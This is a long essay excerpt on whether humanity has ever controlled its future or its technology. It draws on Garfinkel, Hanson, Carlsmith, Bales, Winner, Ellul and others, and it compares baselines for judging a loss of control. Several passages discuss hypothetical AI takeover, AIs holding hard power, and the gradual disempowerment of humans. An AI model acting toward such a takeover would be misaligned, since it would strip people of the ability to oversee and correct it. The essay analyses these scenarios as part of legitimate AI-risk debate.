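Other parts of the essay make a weaker claim. In the abstract, Lee says only that people have "much less control than we think", and someone with little control can still lose it. He also believes that laws and education can nudge the process, and he points out that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. By most of the definitions that fit a driver or a central bank, a captain who can turn a supertanker controls it, even if it turns slowly. Lee gives good reasons to doubt that anyone designs the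 course of technology, but he allows that people may be able to steer it.

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, argues that people will soon have descendants whose values are very unlike their own, even if nobody builds advanced AI. He assumes that human culture can take very different forms, that over the past 100,000 years it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

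In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, an essay for the magazine Quillette, Hanson adds that AIs would be humanity's descendants too. People pass on what shapes their behaviour through culture as well as DNA, and they are now giving AIs tendencies to value friendship, art, law and liberty. Natural selection favours those who favour their descendants, so he considers it an evolutionary mistake to fight AIs for being strange. He compares this to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber, and perhaps kill, those who stayed behind.

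The comparison with space is not very reassuring. If people on Earth had good reason to expect an attack, they could reasonably worry about it before the first ship left. What natural selection favours doesn't settle what anyone should want, either. Hanson himself says the sudden takeover that many people fear would differ from ordinary cultural change. It would be much faster (implausibly fast, he thinks), and a single dominant AI would be less likely than a whole world of them to respect the property of the humans it had made obsolete. He returned to the dispute in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

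### Four baselines

Premise 1 holds for some losses, since nobody can lose an umbrella they never owned, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Courts award injured workers their lost earnings, which are wages the workers never received. A student who oversleeps on the day of the only entrance exam loses the chance of a place. People measure losses against at least four baselines: what someone had, would have had, could have had, or ought to have.

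Garfinkel and Lee challenge the first baseline by denying that humanity had control in the past. Hanson mainly challenges the second, arguing that the future would have departed from present values even without AI.

Philosophers have compared these two baselines in their work on harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes both. An action harms people under the past comparison only if it leaves them worse off than they were before. It harms them under the counterfactual comparison only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been at that later time if the agent had not acted on them at all. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the counterfactual comparison for events in general. An event harms someone overall if and only if that person fares better in the closest possible world where the event never happened, roughly the one that differs from ours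 as little as the event's absence allows. These definitions concern well-being, but the same comparisons can be made for control.

Death at twenty supports the counterfactual comparison. If death simply ends a person's existence, it doesn't put anyone in a bad state, so it is bad because of the decades of life that would otherwise have followed. Theft can support the past comparison. If one thief takes a bicycle five minutes before another would have taken it, the owner ends the day no worse off than otherwise, but the first thief still took the bicycle. The counterfactual comparison has been more popular, but *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) defends the past comparison against the usual counterexamples and argues that it is more plausible.

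Hanson's argument resembles a defence that the first thief might offer. If human values were going to drift beyond recognition anyway, an AI takeover would only take what people were about to lose. This is a fair defence under the counterfactual comparison, but it fails under the past comparison if people had any control beforehand. Timing also matters, because someone whose bicycle is stolen a year early loses a year of cycling. Similarly, if people would have gone on shaping their own affairs for another two centuries, an AI takeover now would deprive them of two centuries of control.

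Neither comparison works well for people not yet born. Whether a country builds advanced AI will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so most people alive in 2200 in a world run by AI would probably never have existed without it. They will never have had control, and they won't be worse off than they would otherwise have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a threshold comparison for such cases, in which an action can harm people by leaving them worse off than they ought to be.

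This fourth baseline matters because of cases like slavery. A child born into slavery never had freedom to lose, but no one would accept that as an answer to the child's complaint. The political theorist Langdon Winner traced some of the alarm about runaway technology to a similar expectation, that people ought to control it.

### An example with numbers

Suppose someone could score humanity's influence over its own long-run course from 0 to 100, using invented numbers for illustration. The score was 10 before AI. Without AI, it would have risen to 12 by some later date, perhaps because international institutions had improved. With a serious effort at cooperation, humanity could have reached 40 by then. The rightful standard, meaning the least influence people ought to have, is 20. In one future with AI, the score on that date is 5, and in another it is 15.

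| Baseline | Score | AI future scoring 5 | AI future scoring 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people had | 10 | 5 lower | 5 higher |
| What they would have had without AI | 12 | 7 lower | 3 higher |
| What they could have had | 40 | 35 lower | 25 lower |
| What they ought to have | 20 | 15 lower | 5 lower |

The future scoring 5 is worse by every baseline. The one scoring 15 is better than the past and the world without AI, but far below what humanity could have reached and somewhat below what it ought to have. Two people could agree on all the facts about this future and still disagree about whether humanity had lost control. The first two baselines give the same verdict on both futures, but a future scoring 11 would be better than the past and worse than the world without AI.

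Humanity would have been below 20 without AI as well, so the shortfall isn't necessarily AI's fault. The Stanford entry's threshold definition counts an action as harmful only if the people affected would otherwise not be in the harmed state. Read plainly, this means that AI doesn't cause harm by leaving the score at 15, or even at 5. The entry also considers a combined definition, under which an action can count as harmful if it meets either the threshold conditions or the counterfactual ones. Its example is the theft of a rich person's convertible, which harms the owner without bringing them anywhere near a threshold. The combined definition would cover the fall from 12 to 5 but still wouldn't count the future scoring 15 as a harm.

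Critics who accept premise 2 would set the first two scores to 0. AI could not then push humanity below either baseline, so the conclusion would follow for both. But the scores need to be 0 or very close to it, because if humanity's influence has only been small, a fall from 10 to 5 still halves it. Changing the first two scores also leaves the other two as they were, so both futures would still fall short of what people could have had and ought to have.

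A single score also doesn't show who has the influence. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales defines "disenfranchisement" as humanity's loss of "whatever influence we would otherwise have" over the decisions that shape civilisation. This baseline is counterfactual. Humanity could exercise that influence through democratic decisions or through the whims of a single human dictator, and in neither case would it be disenfranchised in Bales's sense. Two futures that both score 15 could therefore be very different for nearly everyone living in them.

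### Losing the potential for control

A defender of premise 1 could say that the injured worker did lose something, the ability to earn. But then humanity might have something similar to lose. According to one reply to Garfinkel, even if humanity has never controlled its future, it may have the potential to, and misaligned AI could destroy that potential.

Writers on existential risk have long used this baseline. Bales quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk includes events that would permanently and drastically destroy the "potential for future desirable development" of intelligent life from Earth.

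One of Bales's examples shows that this baseline can differ greatly from the control people had in the past. Humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing civilisation there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People have never had any say in what happens across the galaxy, so they don't lose any control they had there. Bales still considers them largely disenfranchised, because they can no longer shape the broadest course of civilisation, but leaves it somewhat open whether this should count as disempowerment.

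A potential is easy to exaggerate. If Batman doesn't give Robin a new set of golf clubs, Robin is worse off than if Batman had, but Batman hasn't harmed him. Philosophers use this case against the counterfactual comparison. Similarly, humanity could have less influence than in the best imaginable future without having lost anything. The 40 in the example is a serious baseline only if there was a realistic way to reach it.

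*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they both lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lack realistic means of restoring it. Influence here means a practical ability to work through institutions, shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. This is much less than control of history. A parliament that can repeal a law on automated welfare decisions has some of this influence, even if nobody chose how the modern world developed.

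Another reply to Garfinkel makes a stronger claim. Humanity has not had meaningful control so far, but AI will now inevitably take control, so shaping that transition is humanity's first and last opportunity to take control. The person who suggested this admitted that it is less likely to be true than the claim that AI is one such opportunity among others. But if it were true, so much would depend on the transition that it might be reasonable for most work on AI risk to assume it.

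This could be wrong in several ways. If many AI systems competed with one another, the pressures Garfinkel describes could continue and leave nobody in control, human or machine. A bad start might also be reversible, in which case the first opportunity would not be the last. And people might be unable to shape the transition for the same reason the foragers couldn't stop farming. A country that slowed down to develop AI carefully could fall behind one that didn't. Anyone who accepts premise 2 because of competition therefore needs to explain why people could overcome it this time.

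Premise 2 is only that nobody *has* controlled the course of history. To rule out a loss of potential, a critic would have to show that nobody ever *could*. Garfinkel doesn't go that far. He says that no generation gets to choose the future as long as there is strong competition or substantial drift, so people might still be able to choose it if they one day limit both.

### Control of a life and control of the long run

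Only the historical record can show whether premise 2 is true. But even if it is, it concerns the long run, while many fears about AI concern people's own lives. Garfinkel illustrates the difference with *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in a simulated world. He suggests that these people may have almost as much influence on the long-run future as hunter-gatherers had 20,000 years ago, although they plainly have far less say in how they live. A hunter-gatherer could walk away from a quarrel or choose where to sleep. People in the Matrix seem to make choices like these, but their choices don't affect where their bodies are.

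Bales calls losing this kind of control "incapacitation", which happens when AI systems undermine people's power to get food and shelter, form social connections and build meaningful lives. Either incapacitation or disenfranchisement can occur without the other. In Bales's example, humans on Earth keep control of their lives but have no say over the rest of the galaxy. The people in the Matrix have lost control of their lives, but on Garfinkel's view their long-run influence may be about what it was in the Stone Age. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a culture that operates mainly by and for AI systems, in which human participation might become "a form of behavioral management". That would be a serious loss even for people who don't want to steer history.

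*Reframing AI Loss of Control* looks separately at individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity. Chin and colleagues partly agree with Lee about humanity. They think it has no central authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed control loop, and that its goals emerge from the interactions of billions of people and countless institutions. But they reject premise 2 because they think humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" in setting and achieving its goals, and they cite the ban on the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. Whoever is right about humanity, a government can still lose control of its tax system, or a company of its customer service.

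People can also confuse losing control of the future with getting a worse future. Passengers on a ship drifting without a rudder have no more control if the current carries them into a harbour than if it carries them onto a reef. One of Garfinkel's readers argued that AI opens up possibilities that people today would endorse much less than what future humans would otherwise have chosen. Garfinkel agreed, but replied that the same was true of agriculture from the point of view of hunter-gatherers. He thought that the AI transition might turn out much worse by present values than the transition to farming did by the values of hunter-gatherers. That is a separate question from whether people will have less freedom to choose the outcome.

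If "humanity" means the people alive today, a future they would hate looks like a loss of control. If it means whoever is alive at a given time, the loss depends on how much later people can choose for themselves. Those people might have great influence and use it to build a world that people today would find appalling.

Garfinkel would rather not describe the danger as a loss of control over the future. He suggests three more exact versions of the worry:

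- Even the most powerful individuals may have unusually little influence over their own lives or the world around them.
- Future people may be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity may miss a rare opportunity to take control of its future by achieving strong coordination and then locking some things in.

The argument that humanity never had control doesn't defeat any of these. People can have influence over their own lives and surroundings without controlling history, and they can be dissatisfied with a world whether or not anyone chose it. Missing an opportunity to take control would be a loss of potential, though Garfinkel adds that it would be bad only if the generation that took control would have chosen a better future than the one that would come about by default.

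He also points out that all three could happen even if AI systems behave roughly as their users intend. He compares this to the Baruch Plan, a proposal for international control of nuclear weapons, which failed much more because of politics than because of weapon design. His argument should reduce the confidence of anyone who thought that solving the technical problem of alignment would nearly be enough to give humanity control of its future. Research on coordination might then be worth relatively more.

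### Carlsmith's answer to Hanson

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument as follows. Hanson starts by observing that people worried about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims and concludes that the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

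Hanson argues, in part, that AIs will turn out to be fairly similar to people, because developers will design them for human roles and laws and social incentives will restrain them. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, because training an AI to fit into the human economy doesn't guarantee that it has human-like values. The laws that protect people from violence may also stop working if AIs hold most of the hard power.

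One commenter on the essay raised another part of Hanson's argument, that AIs would not necessarily unite against humans. Clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and little sense of belonging to one group. If AIs are similar, a coordinated takeover becomes less likely. Another commenter replied that the result might look much the same to humans unless many of the AIs were reliably aligned with people.

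Hanson also argues that future humans will differ from people today more than those who worry about AI expect. Carlsmith finds this part of the case more interesting, though he has some doubts about the facts. He suspects that the ancient Greeks, on reflection, would be less horrified by present-day values than Hanson supposes. But for the sake of argument, he grants that without AI, human values would drift until the future was worthless from the point of view of people alive today. He replies that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to exert *more* control over it. The drift of human values would be a second problem, and AI would be as much of a problem as before.

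More control need not mean freezing today's values or brainwashing anyone. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that would create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. Someone diverts the boulder towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. This doesn't brainwash Sally, because she never exists.

Hanson's side can appeal to the Greeks again, since people today are glad that the Greeks did not make later generations more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had stopped them from having that goal. The better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, after reflection, that they had not made later values more Greek. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone explained to him why it is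 wrong and he came to agree, he would be glad that he had not prevented later people from abolishing it.

Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reason did much to change values. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by present values even after full reflection, and it is hard to see why people today should follow their example and leave future values alone.

Carlsmith admits he is still somewhat uncomfortable trying to control the values of future people. In the next essay in the series, he calls some aspects of Hanson's critique uncompelling and implausible, but thinks it points to something real. His answer also gives people a reason to want more control but doesn't show that they can get it. If competition and drift defeated every earlier attempt to choose the future, they could defeat this one too.

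## The idea that technology has escaped its makers

People complained that technology was out of control long before anyone built an AI system. In *Autonomous Technology*, Langdon Winner (1977) collected such complaints from novelists, physicists, economists and philosophers. He used the term "autonomous technology" for the idea that technology as a whole follows its own course, independent of human direction. His sources disagree about whether people ever controlled technology. Some believe they did and then lost control, while others believe that control was always an illusion. Garfinkel and Lee also think that nobody directs technology's course, and that nobody ever did.

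### Ellul's technique

Winner starts from *The Technological Society*, which the French sociologist Jacques Ellul published in France in 1954. Its subject is *la technique*, or technique, which Ellul defines as all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have arrived at by reason and that have "absolute efficiency" for their stage of development. Technique in this sense includes bookkeeping systems and advertising campaigns as well as assembly lines.

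Ellul calls technique autonomous because he thinks it has come to develop by its own laws, unconstrained by outside judgement. He says a medieval Christian would have asked whether a new way of making something was righteous, whereas a modern engineer or official asks only whether it works better.

Ellul also says that technique augments itself, meaning it grows without anyone planning the growth. Each advance supplies material for others, as the internal combustion engine did for the car and the submarine. Thousands of trained people are looking for improvements, so once the ingredients for one exist, somebody will find it. He concludes that technique grows geometrically and that individual genius hardly matters any more.

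The best evidence for this is that inventors often reach the same result independently. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber found that this had happened with the telegraph, the telephone and photography. He thought that if neither Alexander Graham Bell nor Elisha Gray had produced a telephone in 1876, someone else would have done so at about the same time. Werner Heisenberg made a similar argument in August 1945, when he and other captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima. Otto Hahn, who had discovered uranium fission, was so shaken that the others feared for his safety. Heisenberg said Hahn bore no special responsibility, because Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have found fission a few years later.

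But simultaneous discovery shows only that a particular inventor was dispensable, and people may still have been able to decide what to do with the invention. Hahn's discovery made a bomb possible, but a government still had to choose to build one. Winner criticises Ellul for blurring this difference between making a discovery in a laboratory and putting it to use.

Ellul's most radical claim is that people no longer choose between techniques. He says they take whichever is most efficient, which a machine could also do, and that the human being becomes "a device for recording effects and results". His claim assumes that one technique is the most efficient, which is true only after somebody has decided what to measure. A coal-fired power station may do best on cost and worst on carbon emissions.

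From this Ellul infers that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy". Winner explains this claim using Immanuel Kant's idea that an autonomous will follows laws it gives itself and none from outside. For technology, the outside law would be human will. If technology doesn't obey human will, then almost by definition people don't govern it. Ellul's conclusion is much broader. People who couldn't direct technology might still govern their friendships, churches and local schools, so he needs the further premise that technique has taken over those as well.

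Ellul leaves some room for freedom. He doesn't deny that individuals act or have an inner life, only that their acts currently influence how society, politics and the economy work. He says things will go the way he describes *if* people fail to pull themselves together. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* points out that Ellul denied being a technological determinist because he believed some earlier societies had kept technique within limits.

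### Three beliefs about mastery

Winner uses "autonomous technology" as a general label for every view that technology is somehow out of human control. He doesn't endorse these views as a set. Whether technology really is out of control, he says, depends on the specific complaint. The complaints share a disappointed expectation. Winner remarks that "out of control" is an interesting verdict only where people expected something to be in control.

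He traces the expectation to three beliefs, all of which sound like common sense.

| Traditional belief | Why it seems obvious | What has unsettled it |
|---|---|---|
| People know best what they themselves have made | They designed it and put it together | Specialists understand only their own part, and most people can't repair the devices they rely on |
| What people make is under their firm control | They made it for a purpose | Weapons programmes and road networks seem to expand by their own momentum, and innovations have effects nobody chose |
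| Technology is neutral, and does good or harm depending on its use | A tool has no purposes of its own | Some technologies favour certain ways of life, as industrial technology did at the expense of medieval ideals |

Some of these doubts are stronger than others. No single person understands a whole airliner, but the manufacturer's staff may understand it well enough between them. The passengers still don't understand it, though, and Winner is mainly asking how much individuals understand about the technologies that affect their lives.

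The belief in mastery has a long history. Aristotle classed slaves and tools together as instruments, and said that masters would need no slaves if a shuttle could weave by itself. In 1620 Francis Bacon ranked three ambitions. He considered seeking power in one's own country vulgar, seeking power for one's country over others more dignified but still covetous, and extending humanity's dominion over the universe the noblest. Winner observes that this tradition treats control as a master's absolute power over a slave and leaves out other political ideas, such as participation and consent. People who expect that much control will see anything less as a failure.

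Not every culture has expected such control. Winner says that some peoples have prospered believing that a harmony in nature would provide for them. He doesn't name any, and he later warns against inventing mythical contrasts with the West. The Anasazi of the American Southwest stripped their forests, and northern China had lost its forests by the thirteenth century. Every society has to control nature a little to survive. Still, if expectations differ, two societies could go through the same change and only one would describe it as technology getting out of control.

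### Drift and the technological imperative

People can lose mastery of technology through drift. They adopt many technologies, each for narrow and sensible reasons, and the effects combine in ways that no person or institution anticipated. Winner retells a small case from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland who adopted the snowmobile in the 1960s.

A schoolteacher first brought a snowmobile to the region for fishing trips. Herders soon found that snowmobiles let them complete the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact, and the tame reindeer went wild. The herds also shrank, possibly because the machines had stampeded pregnant females. Snowmobiles cost money to buy and run, so many families had to sell their animals and eventually leave herding, and a highly egalitarian society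 very quickly became unequal.

Winner says that, from one point of view, the Skolts knew exactly what they were doing when they adopted the snowmobile. But nobody chose the inequality that followed. Herders who could afford a machine gained control of the roundup, and the community lost a way of life in which nearly every family could keep reindeer.

Winner adds that unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom includes anything to prevent them. Industrial societies expect new technology to do more than anyone planned, and they welcome the good surprises and accept the bad ones as part of progress. He calls this a "voluntary determinism". He thinks many effects can be foreseen, though some cannot. City governments, for example, could have predicted rising traffic noise and limited it before it became a danger to health. Where effects could have been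 foreseen, people failed to use control they could have had.

The technological imperative starts from a choice someone has already made. People who adopt a technology must also provide whatever it needs to work. Cars need factories, repair shops, fuel and roads. In the Industrial Revolution, textile machinery needed steam engines, which needed coal and iron. The need to move these goods led to railways and steamships, which needed still more coal and iron. Once a society depends on electricity, anyone who objects to another power station can seem to be objecting to heat and light.

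Winner compares having a technology to having a child, since one decision commits the parents to a long series of others. Parents who have to feed their child haven't necessarily lost control of their lives, because they may have wanted that commitment. Similarly, the imperative binds people only while they keep both the goal and the chosen means. A town can't have cars without roads, but it can decide to have fewer cars. The loss of control is greatest when people didn't know the requirements at the outset and turning back is no longer practical. Winner warns that even people who choose with a clear goal in mind may not foresee these requirements.

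### Reverse adaptation

People are usually thought to start with a purpose and then look for a tool. Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for the opposite, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means available. Introducing an excerpt from Winner's book, Mars Hill Audio finds the same theme in the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who wrote that technique turns means into ends, so that "know-how" becomes an ultimate value.

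Winner took an example from school testing in the United States. Computers could score multiple-choice answers but not essays, so the standard college entrance tests left writing out. Pupils and teachers prepared for what the tests measured, and officials began to worry that basic writing skills were declining. Teachers told the testing organisation that schools wouldn't value writing unless the tests required it. The example partly fills the gap in Ellul's argument about automatic choice. Once a school accepts test scores as the measure of education, the choice of the "best" teaching method is almost automatic, but somebody still chose that measure and could choose another.

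In large organisations, reverse adaptation grows out of planning. An organisation that runs a huge technical system depends on suppliers, customers and politicians, any of whom can disrupt it, so its managers try to control them. They buy suppliers, sign long contracts, influence the agencies that regulate them and advertise to create demand for what they can already produce. Eventually they may try to control the goals the organisation is supposed to serve.

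After NASA, the American space agency, reached its great goal of putting people on the moon, it proposed a space shuttle, new aircraft and missions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter. Winner says the underlying argument for every project was that the country shouldn't break up such a capable team. The government had once used the agency to reach a goal, but now the agency was telling the government what its next goal should be.

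The example is less one-sided than Winner makes it. Congress cut NASA's share of federal spending from more than 4% in the mid-1960s to about 1% a decade later, so the agency could propose new goals but couldn't make politicians pay for all of them. Ellul expected the process to end in a single state that coordinated everything, but Winner himself thinks large organisations with their own purposes would resist any central plan.

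### Complexity and responsibility

Complexity weakens control by making systems hard to understand. Nobody can grasp more than a small part of what a modern society depends on, so people have to take the rest on trust. Electronics hides even processes people could once see, such as the bank transactions that clerks handled face to face before computers took over.

On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered a general mobilisation, which set in motion Germany's long-prepared Schlieffen plan. Just one of the army's forty corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, plus another 140 trains for its supplies. Later that day the kaiser heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke answered that it couldn't be done. The historian Barbara Tuchman, from whom Winner takes the story, cites evidence that the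 army could have halted the plan. If she is right, the machinery was still under human control, but the kaiser didn't know enough about it to overrule his expert.

Complexity can also make responsibility much easier to disown, even when a system does exactly what its leaders want. Adolf Eichmann organised the trains that took millions of people to Nazi death camps. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, his defence called him a "small cog" in a vast system. Lieutenant William Calley's defence made a similar plea after American soldiers massacred civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, while those above him said they hadn't known what was happening. Winner observes that being close to the act and being far from it both count as excuses. The courts still held both men responsible and convicted them.

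Computer programs raised the same problem early on. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out that someone who sets up an evolving program may not fully know what it will do and may not be fully responsible for it. Winner asked what would stop such a program from doing harm. That question has become more pressing with AI agents, which literally direct some of their own actions.

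### Was there ever any mastery?

Some passages in Winner's book support the view that people once had mastery over technology and lost it. He writes that people still have a nominal place in technical systems but have lost their roles as "active, directing agents". According to Ellul, the ancient Greeks distrusted technical activity as immoderate and deliberately kept it modest, and medieval Christians adopted a new technique only if it seemed just before God. On his account, these restraints gave way and mastery ended in the late eighteenth century, when revolutions broke up guilds, communes and other traditional groups, and the isolated individuals who remained turned to technique for security.

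Winner doubts much of this. He agrees that Greek and medieval ideals did little to encourage invention, but not that they held it back. Plato complained that Athenian leaders had filled the city with harbours, docks and walls, but his protests didn't change the city's direction. The suppression Winner does find was more mundane. In 1578 the council of Nuremberg destroyed a craftsman's lathe because he had arranged to sell it to a goldsmith. The council had some control over technology, but much less than Ellul's history requires.

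Other passages support the view that mastery was always an illusion. Winner describes a long tradition of thinkers who doubted that anyone could control the results of an action. Solon of Athens warned that nobody can tell how a thing will end once it has begun, and Machiavelli compared fortune to a river in flood. Hannah Arendt's reason was that every act sets off a chain of reactions with no natural end. Karl Marx argued that people can't freely choose their productive forces (roughly, their tools, machines and sources of energy) because they inherit them from earlier generations. Martin Heidegger went furthest, arguing that the essence of technology comes from Being itself, of which "man never is the master".

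Winner doesn't have to decide between these views, because his baseline is mostly what people expected. But people whose expectations are disappointed haven't necessarily lost anything. Someone who expected an inheritance and received nothing is no poorer than before. So his theory can show that humanity has lost control of technology as a whole only if something like Ellul's history is true, and Winner gives good reasons to doubt that history.

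The theory is easier to defend on a smaller scale, where the baseline is easier to establish. The American government set the goal of reaching the moon, and NASA later began looking for new goals. The kaiser could choose whether to mobilise until he gave the order. The Skolts kept close control of their reindeer before the snowmobile arrived. In each case people controlled something specific and later had less control over it, whether or not anyone had ever steered technology as a whole.

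### Captives of technology or of other people

A common objection to Ellul is that "technique" is too broad to test. If it includes every efficient method, almost anything that happens in a modern society will count as evidence of its power. Winner replies that the everyday word "technology" is just as broad. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that a word can be useful even if its examples don't all share one feature. He takes the vagueness as a sign that public language has fallen behind events. In his own analysis, he distinguishes apparatus, technique, organisations and networks.

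This is a better defence of the word than of the theory, because a vague word can still be useful in conversation, but a theory has to rule something out. Winner suggests testing his idea by working out how much of the American federal budget goes on ends that people chose independently and how much on the demands of technical systems, but he doesn't carry out the test.

Another objection is that Ellul treats an abstraction as an agent when he writes that technique "pursues its own course" and "tolerates no judgment from without". The historian Leo Marx objected to the word "technology" for a similar reason. In a 2010 article that The Frailest Thing discusses, he argued that talk of technology changing people's lives hides the economic and political relations behind the change, and that technology as such "makes nothing happen".

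Winner answers that social scientists treat "society", "family" and "bureaucracy" in the same way and could hardly do otherwise. He also thinks the human-sounding language suits Ellul's thesis that people have put so much of their lives into technique that the two have taken on each other's character. The comparison with bureaucracy is fair up to a point. "The bureaucracy rejected the application" is harmless because anyone can replace it with a statement about what certain officials did. Most of Winner's own mechanisms can also be restated in terms of what people did, as the snowmobile and NASA examples show, but many of Ellul's grander sentences can't.

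Seymour Melman, who studied the American military economy, raised the most practical objection. In *Pentagon Capitalism* he wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men". He argued that describing people as in the grip of a "Frankenstein weapons system" makes it harder to do anything about the weapons, because it draws attention away from the officials who order them. Karl Marx had taken a similar position a century earlier. He described the factory as a mechanical monster that drained the life out of its workers, but he insisted that it still had a master, the capitalist class.

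Winner concedes to Melman that his own approach is one-sided and that similar ideas have sometimes accompanied fascist philosophies. He defends it because the usual ways of talking about politics leave out real questions. The people at the top of a technical system may have only "a comfortable seat for the ride", in which case it is more useful to ask what governs than who governs. He made the same point later when he attacked the social construction of technology, the theory that social groups determine a technology's form.

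Melman's objection fits some of Winner's mechanisms much better than others. The people who lobbied for NASA's new projects had jobs and contracts at stake, and the kaiser gave way to Moltke rather than to the railway timetable itself. Replacing those people might well have changed what happened. But no official or owner planned the new inequality among the Skolts, so there was nobody to replace.

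In his last chapter, Winner returns to Frankenstein, drawing on Mary Shelley's novel instead of the films. Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life, panics and runs away. The creature is gentle at first and asks for a place among people. Victor promises to make it a companion but breaks his word, and the creature kills Victor's bride. In Winner's reading, Victor's fault is refusing to look after his creature while he still could.

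## Technological determinism and the pressure of competition

Once some Skolt herders bought snowmobiles, the rest had to buy them too or lose their part in the roundup. This kind of pressure may be the best argument for technological determinism, the family of claims that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. These claims differ greatly in how much control they leave to people.

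### A fixed order of inventions

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner found two claims in this remark: that technology advances in a fixed order, and that each technology imposes a certain kind of society.

Heilbroner thought the claim about order was roughly right for societies that want to develop productive technology. Inventors often reach the same result independently, most advances are small, and scientists can predict in general terms what technology will be able to do decades ahead. He admitted that this evidence fell well short of proof, but he also argued that new technologies depend on existing manufacturing skill and on other industries. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam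 engine needs large, accurately cast iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century. Other industries also had to supply the parts, which took specialised firms and a large stock of capital.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe sees something similar in AI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, while directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, he said that the main ideas behind neural networks had little effect for a long time because computing was too expensive. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment, he said, somebody was very likely to make the breakthrough.

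Even if technologies have to be developed in a fixed order, people keep a good deal of control, because they can move through it slowly or stop. Societies also influence where they apply what they know. Heilbroner's example is the system of interchangeable parts, which appeared first in France and then in England but did not catch on in either country. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

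Heilbroner was more cautious on the claim about society. A steam-powered factory needs workers in one place at fixed hours, and managers to coordinate them. It doesn't need a capitalist, since the Soviet Union ran much the same factories without any. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager". Heilbroner called his own position "soft determinism", a phrase from William James. On this view, people have little say over how a technology organises work but much more over who owns the factory and who governs the country.

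### Norms, laws and momentum

The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three readings of technological determinism in an essay for *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994). In one, the norm-based reading, a society lets efficiency and productivity override its political and ethical standards, much as Ellul feared. People would then have given up control, but they could in principle recover it by judging technology differently.

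On the law-like reading, the laws of nature and today's technology allow only one possible future, whatever anyone wants, so humans have no control. Bimber thought that only this reading should be called determinism. If it is true, humanity never had control to lose, but it is by far the hardest reading to defend, and Heilbroner's soft version is much weaker.

On the unintended-consequences reading, people choose freely but can't foresee the results, as happened to the Skolts. This limits their control, but it hardly amounts to determinism, because a series of accidents could have gone many ways.

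In his 1983 book on electric power, the historian Thomas Hughes studied whole systems, which included banks, factories and power companies as well as generators and wires. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), he concluded that social pressures and technical possibilities together decided how such systems developed. Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way a system becomes much harder to shape as it grows, because people invest money in it, train for careers in it and write laws around it.

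Technological momentum gives more control to the people who are present early in a system's development, and those who come later may inherit a system they would never have chosen. For example, planners could once have kept American cities compact, but now that suburbs spread for miles, reducing car use means rebuilding the city or running buses at a loss.

Dafoe suspects that writers exaggerate the effects of momentum. Some people say that electric cars, which already existed in the 1920s, could have beaten petrol cars if companies had invested more in them. He thinks the successful technology usually had better costs and benefits and would have won anyway. The two explanations are hard to tell apart afterwards, since both fit a world full of petrol cars. But if momentum is the explanation, people had control early on and used it carelessly, whereas if petrol cars were always going to win,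 there was little to control.

### Dafoe's mechanism

In 2015, Dafoe proposed a way to reconcile the determinists with their critics. He first separated the claims that people call technological determinism. These include momentum, unintended consequences and "technological politics", in which some people use technology to control others. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, helped cavalry reach a riot quickly. None of these claims explains the long-run trends that impressed the determinists, such as the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, or the way archaeologists tend to find simpler societies the deeper they dig.

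Historians and sociologists who study one invention closely usually find people arguing, changing their minds and running into dead ends. They tend to become constructivists, who hold that people's choices and ideas decide what a technology becomes. Scholars who compare whole civilisations over centuries tend towards determinism. Dafoe argues that both can be right, because different causes matter at different scales. He compares this to the study of waves. People who study wind or throw stones into a pond can explain ripples but not tides. If someone else notices that the water rises and falls with the position of the Moon, the others would be wrong to dismiss the pattern just because nobody has yet explained how the Moon moves water.

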